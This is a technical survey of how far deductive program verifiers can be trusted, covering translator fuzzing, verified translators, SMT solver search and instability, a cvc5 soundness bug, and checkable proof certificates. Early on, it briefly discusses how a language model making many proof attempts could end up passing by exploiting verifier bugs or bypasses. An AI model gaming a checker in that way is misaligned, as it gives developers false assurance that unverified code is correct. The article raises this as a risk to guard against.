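A crash in a verifier is a nuisance, but it does not threaten the tool's verdicts because it does not certify anything. In *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers*, Nauta, Gerhold and Huisman (2026) looked only for crashes in VerCors, a verifier for concurrent programs, and disabled its back end during their measurements. They found, for example, that an empty `enum` block crashed the tool and that its C++ front end failed on names containing only the letters u and l. Their approach also found two new issues in another verifier, VeriFast, and none in Dafny, possibly because of the earlier fuzzing.

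Donaldson, who has spent years finding soundness bugs, is "not fully sold" on the danger they pose in practice, and mentions a debate about it at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. He has good reason for doubt. A soundness bug does harm only if the program also contains a mistake and the bug happens to hide it. Fuzzers produce strange programs that few people would write, and the number of bugs they find doesn't measure how often ordinary code triggers them. Donaldson adds that this number depends as much on how thoroughly others have already tested a tool as on the quality of the fuzzer.

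The argument is weaker for machine-generated code. A developer who writes one proof is unlikely to stumble on a translator bug, but a language model may submit thousands of attempts, and the pipeline keeps whichever one the tool accepts. If the claim is false, only an attempt that exploits a bug or a bypass can succeed, so the process selects for those attempts. These fuzzing studies give no figures for how often that happens, but the possibility is a reason to want better evidence about the translator than a long history of use by people.

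### Proving the translator once and for all

Nezamabadi and colleagues wrote a new translator for part of Dafny and proved it correct in the proof assistant HOL4. Their subset has integers, Booleans, strings, arrays, loops and methods that may call one another recursively. It lacks classes, algebraic data types and functions as values, all of which are common in real Dafny code.

They first defined the language with an interpreter, a function that computes the result of running any program in the subset. They then proved the weakest-precondition rules sound for this interpreter, and finally proved that their translator generates only conditions that the rules permit. Several of the rules' side conditions are necessary for soundness, such as a check that the variables on the left of an assignment are distinct. The team usually added or changed such checks after finding that the proof required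 them. Developers who only test a translator could easily miss a necessary check.

The main example is McCarthy's 91 function, a standard exercise for verifiers. For n above 100, it returns n − 10. Otherwise, it calls itself on n + 11 and then calls itself again on the result. It returns 91 for every n up to 100, though this is not obvious from the code.

The termination proof shows that 111 − n gets smaller at each recursive call. For the outer call, the result of the inner call must be larger than n, which only the function's own postcondition guarantees. The termination proof therefore uses the postcondition that it is helping to prove. The published rules for recursive procedures went wrong in this kind of reasoning in the 1980s. Here the reasoning is not circular, because the soundness theorem allows the postcondition to be assumed only for calls with a smaller value of 111 − n.

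The other half of the work is a compiler from the same subset to CakeML, a functional language that already has a compiler proved correct down to machine code. The new compiler turns loops into recursive functions and early returns into exceptions. It also reverses the order of arguments, because CakeML evaluates them from right to left while the Dafny model evaluates them from left to right. The correctness theorem is that if a Dafny program finishes successfully and the compiler produces output for it, the CakeML program ends in a matching state. The theorem does not cover programs that fail or run forever, but successful verification excludes those.

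For the 91 function, the team combined all these results into one theorem about the compiled code: given n, the CakeML function returns 91 if n ≤ 100 and n − 10 otherwise. Accepting this theorem does not require trusting Dafny's verifier, its compilers or the model of Dafny, because the statement is only about CakeML. Even an error in the unverified front end that reads the source file could not make the theorem false.

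So far this is a demonstration, not a replacement for Dafny. The translator is not connected to an SMT solver, so the team had to prove the verification conditions by hand in HOL4. They did this for the 91 function and for a method that swaps two array elements, and they say the manual approach does not scale well. The compiler is further along, and the team has used it to compile and run 18 example programs.

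### Checking each translation

Parthasarathy and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove today's translators sound once and for all. The translators are large, and they are written in languages that lack a complete formal model (C# for Dafny and Scala for Viper). The team instead modified the existing Viper-to-Boogie translator so that each run also produces a proof that the particular translation is sound. Isabelle then checks the proof.

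A Boogie program is incorrect if some run reaches an `assert` statement whose condition is false. Viper programs can fail in a similar way, or by reading memory without permission. The generated proof shows that every failing run of the Viper program has a matching failing run of the Boogie program, so if the Boogie program has no failing runs, neither does the Viper program. It combines smaller proofs for the individual statements and keeps track of checks that the translator performed elsewhere.

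If the translator makes a mistake that affects soundness, the proof for that program fails and the user finds out. Developers can therefore keep working in Scala and optimise their encodings, though they may have to update the proof generator when they change an encoding. In the team's evaluation on a varied set of Viper programs, the tool generated a proof for every program, and Isabelle accepted them all.

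The supported subset of Viper leaves out several features, most notably loops. The team describes loops as straightforward to add, since an invariant works much like the contract of a method call. Predicates, which developers use to describe structures such as linked lists, and functions that read the heap would take more work. The guarantee also assumes that the models of Viper and Boogie are correct. It covers only the translation from Viper to Boogie, so the generation of formulas, the solver's answer, and any earlier translation from Rust or Go into Viper need separate checks.

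### Building the verifier inside a proof assistant

In the third approach, developers write the verifier as a library inside a proof assistant. The statement "if these conditions hold, the program is correct" is a theorem there, so there is no separate translator to check. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses such a verifier, called Velvet, and in which language models write the specifications, programs and invariants. Velvet is a Lean library for programs with loops and mutable variables, and Velvet programs also run as ordinary Lean programs.

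One example program in Velvet decides whether a number is not prime by trying divisors up to its square root. Velvet generates 15 verification conditions, each an ordinary Lean theorem, and automation proves 14 of them. The remaining condition is the number-theoretic fact that checking divisors up to the square root is enough. A person or a language model can write the missing proof directly in Lean, whereas a Dafny developer whose solver fails on such a condition has to add hints and try again.

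This remedy is older than Lean and has the best record on large software. According to Nezamabadi and colleagues, the proof of the seL4 kernel extensively used a condition generator built inside Isabelle, based on program logics that its author had proved sound and complete.

Velvet's main limitations are weaker automation and narrow coverage. Feng and colleagues report that SMT solvers handle a smaller share of proof obligations in Lean than in Dafny, which leaves more for people or models to prove. Velvet also covers only programs written in Velvet. A team with an existing Rust library would have to rewrite it or translate it into Lean, and a faulty translation would make the verified program differ from the deployed one.

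## How automatic solvers search, and when their answers fail

An SMT solver proves a verification condition by ruling out every counterexample. The argument for `upper_bound` is short enough to follow in full.

### One obligation, step by step

The second obligation is that a pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Written for the solver, with the goal negated, it has four parts:

- The index is in range: 0 ≤ i < len(a).
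- The invariant holds before the pass: ∀j. 0 ≤ j < i → a[j] ≤ ub.
- The new bound `ub_new` is a[i] if a[i] > ub, and otherwise ub.
- The invariant fails after the pass: ¬∀j. 0 ≤ j < i + 1 → a[j] ≤ ub_new.

Shah and colleagues show how a solver refutes this:

1. It names the counterexample. If the invariant fails after the pass, it fails at some index k, so 0 ≤ k < i + 1 and a[k] > ub_new. Logicians call this skolemization.
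2. It applies the old invariant to k. If k < i, then a[k] ≤ ub.
3. It splits into two cases, k < i and k ≥ i.
4. In the first case a[k] ≤ ub, and ub is never larger than ub_new. This contradicts a[k] > ub_new.
5. In the second case k is at least i and less than i + 1, so k = i. Then a[k] = a[i], which is also at most ub_new, another contradiction.

Both cases fail, so no counterexample exists and the answer is "unsat". Step 5 works only because indices are whole numbers. If fractions were allowed, k could be i + ½.

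### The SAT solver and the theory modules

A SAT solver handles the case splits. It works on formulas that combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", so it treats each basic statement, such as k < i, as one variable and ignores its meaning. Theory modules, each covering a subject such as arithmetic or equality, check whether the chosen statements can all hold together.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, illustrate this with a small formula:

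x < 0 ∧ y < 0 ∧ (x + y > 0 ∨ x·y < 0)

The first two statements must be true, and the arithmetic module finds no conflict between them. The SAT solver then tries x + y > 0. The arithmetic module reports a conflict, because two negative numbers cannot have a positive sum. The SAT solver goes back and makes x + y > 0 false, which forces x·y < 0 to be true. That is also impossible for two negative numbers, and there are no choices left to undo, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

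A module returns a conflict as a clause, a list of statements at least one of which must be true. For the first conflict, the clause is "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0 or x + y ≤ 0". It holds for all numbers, so the SAT solver can use it to rule out the same combination in every later branch. This design is called CDCL(T), where CDCL stands for "conflict-driven clause learning" and T for the theories.

In Sundance, the equality module groups equal terms in the query. When k and i are in the same group, it also groups a[k] and a[i] together. The arithmetic module first solves the inequalities as if fractions were allowed. If the solution gives a whole-number variable the value 2.5, the module tries "at most 2" and "at least 3" separately. When the variables have no bounds, this splitting may never end, so Sundance can time out even on problems without multiplication.

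### Patterns and missing instances

Step 2 is the hardest to automate because the invariant applies to infinitely many values of j, and the solver has to pick the useful ones. Program verifiers guide the choice by attaching a pattern, also called a trigger, to almost every "for all" statement. The invariant's pattern is a[j], so the solver creates an instance for each term of the form a[…] that it finds in the query. This search is called e-matching.

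Naming the counterexample introduced the term a[k], which triggers the instance that the proof needs. The query also contains a[i], which triggers an instance that is true but useless because its condition, i < i, is always false.

If no term fits the pattern, the solver misses even an obvious contradiction. Suppose that a query consists of two statements:

- ∀x. P(x), with the pattern f(x)
- ¬P(c)

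Setting x to c gives P(c), which contradicts the second statement. But the solver creates an instance only when it finds a term of the form f(…), and the query contains none, so it answers "unknown". If another part of the query mentioned f(c), even in a fact unrelated to P, the solver could create the instance and complete the proof. Developers therefore sometimes add an assertion that looks pointless but supplies the missing term.

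A pattern that matches more terms can fix this, but it can also make a solver run forever. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example ∀x. f(x + 1) > f(x), with the pattern f(x), together with f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0. The term f(0) triggers the instance f(1) > f(0), which contains the new term f(1), and that triggers the next instance. After three rounds the solver has f(3) > f(2) > f(1) > f(0) > 0, which contradicts f(3) < 0. Without f(3) < 0 in the query, there would be no contradiction and the rounds would continue indefinitely.

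### Limits on depth, time and resources

Verifiers therefore limit how deep a chain of instances may go. Terms in the original query have depth 0, and in the simplest scheme each instance creates terms one level deeper than the term that triggered it. A limit of 3 is just enough for the example.

Dafny's limit was too low for a lemma about powers of 2 from the IronFleet project. To prove the value of 2⁶⁴, Z3 had to unfold a recursive definition 64 times, but the limit stopped it after 32. On some runs Z3 still proved the lemma because it happened to explore smaller powers first and could reuse that work. Cebeci and colleagues made the proof reliable by doubling the limit.

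The solver also has an overall limit, set in seconds or in resource units, which count some of its internal operations. A limit in seconds makes the verdict depend on the speed of the machine. Resource units reduce this problem, but *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023) reports that the count often excludes work inside the theory modules and can change between solver versions.

### Proof instability

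The order in which a solver explores the cases can decide whether it finds a proof at all. In their 2025 paper, Cebeci and colleagues reduce the problem to two statements:

- A(0) ∨ B(0)
- ∀x. ¬A(x) ∧ ¬B(x), with the pattern A(x)

Setting x to 0 refutes this immediately, and the term A(0) is there to trigger that instance. But Z3's pattern matching ignores any statement that makes no difference to the current branch. If Z3 first makes A(0) true, it creates the instance and answers "unsat". If it satisfies the first statement through B(0) instead, A(0) no longer matters, so Z3 doesn't create the instance and answers "unknown". When the team made Z3 choose branches at random, it succeeded half the time.

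Names, the order of assertions and the random seed can influence the choices a solver makes during its search. Renaming a variable may therefore cause a proof to fail, even though the program's meaning hasn't changed. Researchers call this proof instability.

Zhou and colleagues built Mariposa to measure this instability. The tool makes 60 variants of a query by shuffling its assertions, 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the random seed. A query counts as unstable if Z3 proves some variants but not others within 60 seconds. Mariposa uses statistical tests to avoid counting queries that almost always succeed or almost always fail. A query also counts as unstable if the three kinds of change lead to different verdicts.

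The team applied this to 17,043 queries from six verification projects. With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6% were unstable. The worst project was a Dafny version of the security software Komodo, with 103 unstable queries out of 2,054, or 5.0%. In a smaller version of Komodo, which its developers had restricted to a logic that algorithms can decide, 0.52% of queries were unstable. These figures probably understate the instability developers face, because the queries come from finished projects whose developers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs.

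Raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds helped little, and many unstable queries remained unstable. Trying several random seeds, a common way to test for instability, missed much of it. In the Dafny version of Komodo, shuffling alone exposed 36.9% of the unstable queries, and reseeding alone exposed 3.9%.

Upgrading the solver can make queries unstable or cause proofs to fail. Zhou and colleagues found 285 queries that were stable in one version of Z3 and unstable in a version released a year later. They traced 192 of these to two small code changes that affected the order of the alternatives in an "or". Z3's developers, who had independently identified the same two changes, have since merged a fix. More recently, Shah and colleagues report that when Verus switched from Z3 4.12.5 to 4.16.0, proofs failed in six projects that depend on Verus, as well as in its own tests and standard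 library.

Verus queries have generally been more stable than Dafny queries. *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification* (2025) ran Mariposa on Verus projects and found no unstable queries among 363 from IronKV and 5 among 1,472 from Splinter.

The problem also affects other uses of SMT solvers. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, tested Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 query variants from model checking, symbolic execution and a solver competition. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source, but for Z3 on hard model-checking queries the figure was 29%. The study also counts a query as unstable if its running time varies enough, so its percentages are not comparable with Mariposa's. Harder queries tended to be less stable, so the problem may be worse when verifying complicated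 code.

Researchers disagree about how much of this instability is inevitable. Cebeci and colleagues (2025) examined 11 unstable queries and found a fixable cause for each: six were due to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to patterns that did not behave as the developers expected. Three of the queries had timed out in every variant but took less than a second after the bug fixes. The team conjectures that most instability comes from such engineering faults, but 11 queries that were not selected systematically are weak evidence for such a general claim.

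Later work by Cebeci and colleagues is stronger evidence. A term's depth can depend on which chain of instances reaches it first, and this affects whether the next instance is within the limit. They changed Z3 to track the shallowest route it has found to each term, and Z3 has included this change since version 5.0. They tested it on 100 variants of each of 55 of Mariposa's most persistently unstable queries. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, but timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779, so about a third of the 5,500 variants still failed.

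Another remedy is to send the solver less information. In *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of the instability in existing query sets to irrelevant context and present a tool that filters it out. Developers can also do this by hand. The team behind vWasm, one of the Mariposa projects, used few "for all" statements, chose patterns manually and switched off the solver's nonlinear arithmetic reasoning. Only 4 of vWasm's 1,755 queries were unstable, but few projects can put in that much work.

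### Sundance and the bias towards Z3

Shah and colleagues wrote Sundance to test whether a solver with fewer heuristics could be easier to understand and stabilise while still proving enough. It has only the features that program verifiers normally need. Excluding CaDiCaL, the existing SAT solver it calls, Sundance is 13,612 lines of Rust, about 4% of the size of cvc5 and under 3% of the size of Z3.

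The main test used 4,086 queries from four Verus projects that were not used to develop Sundance. The table shows the share of queries each solver proved within 60 seconds, along with results for Dafny and for F*, another verification language.

| Solver | Lines of code | Verus, held-out | Dafny | F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, without proofs | 519,367 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Z3, with proofs | 519,367 | 97.7% | 66.5% | 97.7% |
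| cvc5, with proofs | 358,294 | 95.3% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
| Sundance, with proofs | 13,612 | 90.2% | 73.7% | 56.7% |
| Alt-Ergo, without proofs | not reported | 82.8% | 70.4% | 59.3% |

"With proofs" means that the solver also recorded its reasoning as a certificate.

Z3 leads partly because of how the queries were made. Every query comes from a project that its developers had already verified with Z3. If Z3 had failed on one, they would have rewritten the code or the annotations until it succeeded. The verifiers' patterns and settings are also tuned to Z3. When Zhou and colleagues converted Komodo's Dafny queries for cvc5 in 2023, cvc5 solved only about 14% of them. So the table doesn't show which solver would do best on a project developed with a solver other than Z3.

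The evaluation is also biased in Sundance's favour because the team left out queries with features that Sundance doesn't support, such as bit-vectors and nonlinear arithmetic. Sundance could handle 91.3% of the held-out Verus queries before this selection. It is a credible alternative for many obligations, but a project that relies on those features would still need another solver.

### Wrong "unsat" answers

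A wrong "unsat" is much worse than an "unknown" or a false counterexample, because the verifier reports success and nobody has a reason to look further.

Testers therefore fuzz the solvers as well as the translators, and again the hard part is telling when an answer is wrong. One method is to give the same formula to two solvers and investigate any disagreement, but this doesn't work for features that only one solver has.

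Another way to test a solver is to build formulas whose answer is known in advance, as Winterer, Zhang and Su did in 2020 with a technique called semantic fusion. For example, the formulas x > 5 and y < 0 are each satisfiable. A tester can introduce z = x + y and replace x in the first formula with z − y. The combined formula looks harder but must still be satisfiable, so an answer of "unsat" would reveal a soundness bug.

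Such campaigns have found soundness bugs in widely used solvers, though the formulas they use are again unlike ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues cite six papers on finding soundness bugs and only one, about a tool called Janus, on finding cases where a solver wrongly gives up.

A recent bug in cvc5 came to light through ordinary use. The software firm TBTL was testing NAVe, its verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the private data behind it. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* explains that cvc5 answered "unsat" for a formula that had solutions. The team reduced the formula to a single equation:

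2w₀ + w₁ = 4

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at a large prime. The equation has several easy solutions, such as w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4.

The solver treats w₁ + 2w₀ as a two-digit binary number, although nothing in the formula restricts w₀ and w₁ to 0 or 1. Two binary digits can total at most 3, so the solver wrongly rules out a total of 4. Its code tested whether the total was too large before it tested whether the variables were binary digits. One such mistake can make the solver return "unsat" for an entire query, however long the query is.

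The fix moved six lines of code, and cvc5's developers merged it on 27 February 2026. The bug affected one of cvc5's two methods for finite fields. TBTL names two verifiers that use this method, NAVe and the open-source version of Picus, but it does not name any deployed program that wrongly passed because of the bug. Dafny and Verus normally call Z3 instead of cvc5, so the bug did not affect their results in normal use.

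### What heuristics put at risk

The cvc5 bug was an invalid inference, whereas instability comes from choices about what to try next. A heuristic may pick a useless instance or explore the cases in an unlucky order, which can waste time or keep the solver from finding a proof. But as long as each step is valid, these choices cannot make the solver report a satisfiable query as unsatisfiable, because every instance of a true "for all" statement is true and a case split covers every possibility.

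If a solver proves one of 60 variants of a query and fails on the rest, the one success is still a proof. A language model may therefore rephrase its annotations until the solver accepts them, provided that it does not change the specification or the program, or bypass any checks. The result may be hard to reproduce, so anyone who wants to rerun the verification should have the exact query, solver version, settings and random seed.

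Failures are much harder to interpret. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) used Claude to develop verified versions of 37 algorithms, mostly from graph theory. When a proof obligation failed or timed out, the statement could be false, an invariant could be too weak, a needed fact could be missing, or the query could be too large.

The solver timed out on the proof of the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which analyses the paths through a graph, because the query was too large. The main method still had 36 timeouts when Claude had hidden only some of the definitions from the solver. Hiding them consistently and proving the necessary facts in separate lemmas removed every timeout and reduced resource use from 2,098 million units to 144 million.

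Dafny normally sends several obligations to the solver together, and some that pass alone fail in a group. Checking them separately reduced the solver's work on one algorithm from 113.2 million resource units to 5.2 million, but on Borůvka's algorithm the same change made the solver run out of memory until Claude hid part of the context.

Other proofs failed because the statements were false. Wesselink and colleagues had a tool that ran a Python version of each algorithm on random inputs and looked for cases that broke the claimed invariants. They used it on seven obligations that still failed after every attempt to make the proof easier, and all seven turned out to be false.

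## Solver answers that carry a checkable certificate

A solver that answers "satisfiable" can return a model, an assignment of values that makes the formula true. Anyone can check a model by putting its values into the formula. For the equation 2w₀ + w₁ = 4, which cvc5 got wrong, the values w₀ = 0 and w₁ = 4 show that the equation is satisfiable. An "unsatisfiable" answer means that no assignment works, so no single assignment can confirm it, and there is nothing to check unless the solver records its reasoning.

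Program verifiers depend on "unsat" answers, which are harder to check than "sat" answers. Philipp (2026) points out in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that much security analysis also depends on them. For example, "no attack path exists" is usually an "unsat" answer.

### A refutation in two steps

The simplest certificates come from SAT solvers, whose formulas consist of clauses. Take these four:

1. x ∨ y
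2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Each clause rules out one of the four ways to assign true or false to x and y, so no assignment satisfies them all. Larger formulas have too many assignments to list, so a certificate instead adds clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true. A simple check confirms that each added clause follows from the earlier ones.

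Philipp refutes the four clauses in two steps. In LRAT, a widely used certificate format, x is 1, y is 2, a minus sign means "not", and a 0 ends each list:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which consists of x alone. The hints, clauses 1 and 2, follow the first 0. To verify the line, a checker sets x to false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true. These values make clause 2 false, which is a contradiction, so x must be true.

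The second line adds the empty clause, with hints 5, 3 and 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and these values make clause 4 false. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable.

A unit clause is a clause with only one possibility left, and unit propagation is the process of working out what follows from such clauses. Clause 5 is necessary because each of the original clauses leaves two possibilities open, so propagation could not start without it.

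### What DRAT leaves to the checker

DRAT, the format from which LRAT developed, would record the same proof as `1 0` and `0`, with no clause numbers or hints. Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, explains that the format should be compact and easy for solvers to write, so that many of them would support it. Because DRAT omits the hints, the checker has to search for the clauses that become unit. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, note that a single step may require propagating thousands of unit clauses, and that scanning the whole formula for each would be very slow.

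Fast DRAT checkers therefore need clever data structures and shortcuts, which add code that could be wrong. Heule's checker, DRAT-trim, ignores instructions to delete unit clauses because this makes it simpler and faster. The shortcut can make a valid proof invalid or the reverse, so DRAT-trim prints a warning.

With hints, an LRAT checker doesn't have to search for the clauses it needs. It looks up the named clauses in order and confirms that each one before the last leaves one possibility and that the last leaves none. The checker is simple enough to prove correct, and Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did so in Coq and ACL2. Their Coq theorem states that if the checker returns "true", the formula is unsatisfiable. The theorem holds for every formula and assumes nothing about the source of the proof steps, which may be buggy or even malicious.

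In this arrangement, the solver writes a DRAT proof, DRAT-trim checks it and adds hints, and a verified checker checks the hinted proof against the original formula. Neither the solver nor DRAT-trim has to be trusted. DRAT-trim might even turn an incorrect proof into a correct one, but this would do no harm.

The team tested both checkers on part of the computer proof that solved the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring whole numbers. That part adds 68,667 clauses. The Coq checker took 8 minutes and 25 seconds. The ACL2 checker took less than 9 seconds and was almost as fast as the unverified checker DRAT-trim, so proving a checker correct need not make it slow.

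### Equality, instances and inequalities

An SMT certificate contains the same kind of clause steps, plus theory lemmas, which are clauses that hold because of what the statements mean. Each kind of theory lemma needs its own check. The proof that a pass through the loop in `upper_bound` preserves the invariant uses most of these kinds.

Under the equality rule, a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs. *Extending DRAT to SMT* (Hitarth, Codel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the assertions x = y and f(x) ≠ f(y). The certificate adds the lemma "f(x) = f(y) or x ≠ y", and unit propagation then derives a contradiction. In `upper_bound`, the same rule gives a[k] = a[i] from k = i.

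**Quantifier instances.** The certificate records a "for all" statement and the term to substitute. For the loop invariant, the term is k, the index of the supposed counterexample. The solver may have tried thousands of other terms before it found k, but the checker only makes one substitution and compares the result.

**Linear arithmetic.** The inequalities x ≥ 1 and −x ≥ 0 cannot both hold, because adding them gives 0 ≥ 1. The certificate gives a non-negative multiplier for each inequality, here 1 and 1, so that the multiplied inequalities add up to an obviously false statement. These multipliers are called Farkas coefficients, and Farkas' lemma guarantees that they exist whenever linear inequalities have no common solution in the real numbers. Checking them takes only multiplication and addition, although finding them takes an optimisation algorithm.

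In the first case of the `upper_bound` proof, k < i, the contradiction comes from three inequalities:

- a[k] − ub_new > 0
- ub − a[k] ≥ 0
- ub_new − ub ≥ 0

With all multipliers equal to 1, everything on the left cancels and 0 > 0 remains.

In the second case, no Farkas coefficients justify the step from i ≤ k < i + 1 to k = i, because that step is valid only for whole numbers. Philipp's certificates include a separate rounding step that turns k < i + 1 into k ≤ i.

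One kind of step that is safe in SAT certificates becomes unsafe here. The "RAT" in DRAT and LRAT stands for "resolution asymmetric tautology", a rule that lets a proof add a clause that doesn't follow from the formula, provided that the addition cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Solvers use this rule to record some of their more powerful techniques. Hitarth and colleagues show how it fails with the formula

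(¬p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r) ∧ (q ∨ ¬r)

where p means x < 0, q means x ≥ 1 and r means x ≥ 2. The value x = 2 satisfies it. The RAT rule permits adding p, because a SAT checker sees no obstacle to making p and q both true. But no number is both below 0 and at least 1, so the extended formula has no solution. SMT certificates in this style therefore have to exclude RAT steps.

### Formats and checkers for SMT proofs

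Developers of SMT solvers have not settled on one certificate format. The main alternatives differ in how they divide the work between the solver and the checker.

Alethe is a proof format with a syntax close to SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. The extended abstract *Alethe* (2021) explains that a proof may contain both small and large steps, and that a powerful checker has to fill in what the large ones omit. The usual checker is Carcara, written in Rust. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but Isabelle can also reconstruct Alethe proofs, and Rocq can do so for some of the rules. In *PICID* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues produced Alethe proofs from a neural network verifier, and over 99% of them passed. PICID gave one wrong answer in the evaluation, and the proof for that answer showed which steps could have caused the error.

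The solver cvc5 has its own proof format, the Cooperating Proof Calculus (CPC), which covers more theories than Alethe. It has more than 662 rules, including rules for strings and higher-order logic. Ethos, a checker written in C++, reads the definitions of these rules from a separate file. Anyone who relies on Ethos trusts that file as well as the checker.

*Lean-SMT* (Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the same cvc5 proofs step by step inside Lean, whose kernel then checks the whole proof. It supports about 200 of the 662 rules. Most of these correspond to a theorem that the team proved once in Lean, so a mistake in a rule would show up when they tried to prove it. Reconstruction also catches mismatches between the two logics. SMT-LIB assumes that every type has at least one member, but Lean allows empty types, so reconstruction fails if a step relies on a member that cannot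 be proved to exist in Lean.

SMTCoq, an older tool, uses a checker that its developers proved correct in Coq. The checker is fast, but any change to the proof format requires a new correctness proof. SMTCoq can check proofs from CVC4, a predecessor of cvc5, and from versions of the veriT solver up to 2016.

Mohamed and colleagues compared three of these checkers on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from a solver competition, with a limit of 20 minutes each.

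| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Passed | Passed without holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 with Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| cvc5 with Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT with SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

The last column matters most. A hole is a step that the solver states without justification, and the checkers verify only the steps around it. About 15% of the proofs that Ethos passed contain at least one hole. Such a proof is useful for finding bugs but is not a certificate, because its conclusion that the formula is unsatisfiable depends on the unjustified steps being right. Anyone who reports that a checker "accepted" a proof should say whether it had holes.

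Lean-SMT has a smaller trusted base than Ethos but checks fewer proofs. It fully checked about 65% of the proofs cvc5 produced, compared with 84% for Ethos, and on most problems it took less than ten times as long. On a separate set of problems from Isabelle users, it replayed 98% of the proofs in under a second each.

Hitarth and colleagues' eDRAT format extends DRAT with definitions of terms and a label for theory lemmas. The solver records each lemma without a justification. Their checker, Valido, first runs DRAT-trim on the clause steps, treating the lemmas as given. DRAT-trim reports which lemmas the proof used, and Valido checks only those. For linear arithmetic over real numbers, an untrusted program finds the Farkas coefficients, and a small program proved correct in Lean checks them.

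This lets solvers produce proofs with little extra computation. In cvc5, writing eDRAT proofs added less than 10% to the running time, while two other formats it supports made the solver 2 to 17 times slower. Checking eDRAT proofs took about the same time as checking the alternatives, or less.

The saving has two drawbacks. An eDRAT proof starts after the solver has simplified the formula and converted it to clauses, so checking the proof doesn't catch a mistake in that conversion. The first version of Valido also had proved-correct checkers for only two theories, neither with quantifiers. Shah and colleagues extended it for Sundance with quantifier steps and the option to have another SMT solver confirm theory lemmas. Anyone who uses that option must trust the second solver, unless it supplies its own checkable proof.

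### Why program verifiers leave the proofs unchecked

Proof formats and checkers have existed for years, but Shah and colleagues observe that "program verifiers do not check solver proofs". They attribute this to the difficulty of producing the proofs. In most solvers, every component has to justify its reasoning in small steps, and some optimisations have to be switched off. Z3, which Dafny and Verus use, has its own proof format, but it is coarse and doesn't cover all of Z3's features.

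Their measurements support this explanation. With proof production switched on, Z3 lost about a third of the Dafny queries it could otherwise prove within a minute, and a developer who wanted certificates would have had to repair those proofs. The loss was smaller on Verus queries, about two percentage points on the held-out set and eight on the set that guided Sundance's development, so overhead alone explains less there.

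Sundance avoids most of the overhead because its components exchange only clauses with the SAT solver, and the certificate is a record of those clauses. On the held-out Verus queries, it proved 75.4% within one second, compared with 62.1% for Z3 with proofs. Z3 proved more when both had a minute. Valido accepted every certificate that Sundance produced in the evaluation except one, on which it timed out.

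### Certifying every query from Verus

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a preprint from November 2026, goes further than these tools. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had AI agents extend Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsat", and then build verified checkers for the certificates. The agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs. Philipp reviewed the specifications, but no human reviewed the rest.

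The certificates combine LRAT-style hints with the theory steps described above. The paper's complete example shows in eight steps that a = b, p(a) and ¬p(b) cannot all be true. Three steps copy the assertions, one applies the equality, three handle "not" and "if and only if", and the last derives the empty clause. Other kinds of steps cover rewriting terms and introducing new names, so the certificate includes work that eDRAT leaves out.

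Z3 still cannot justify some of its steps, and it marks these as holes. In this format, a hole always fails the check. The checker follows the hints backwards from the empty clause to find the steps that the refutation needs. All of those steps must pass, but holes elsewhere do not affect the result.

A query counts as certified only if two checkers accept its certificate. Agents first wrote a specification and soundness proof in Isabelle, from which Isabelle generated a reference checker. Different agents then wrote a faster checker in Rust, with its own parser and data structures, and verified it with Verus. Queries about the individual bits of machine numbers go through a third checker, which translates them into pure SAT and checks an LRAT proof.

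Two checkers protect against more mistakes than one, but these two are not fully independent. The agents that wrote the Rust version read the Isabelle theories and copied the specification line by line, and nobody has proved that the copy matches. Nearly all the agents also used the same model, so they may have misunderstood the same things.

The system certified all 3,726 queries that Verus generated for 20 Rust crates (packages). Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the bit-level checker handled the other 16. The crates are Philipp's own. Nine come from an earlier tutorial, and an agent wrote eight to explore Verus's features. The remaining three are the project's checkers, which account for 3,533 of the queries, about 95%. Philipp states that the result doesn't estimate coverage for arbitrary Verus code. A test on a large third-party project would be much stronger evidence.

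Certifying and validating all the queries took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus itself. The ratio varies a lot between crates. For the largest, checking took more than seven times as long as verification. These times come from a laptop that was also doing other work.

On pure SAT proofs, the new LRAT checker was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, and about eight times faster than cake_lpr, an existing verified checker. However, cake_lpr gives a stronger guarantee because its proof extends to the machine code, while the new checker relies on the Rust compiler being correct.

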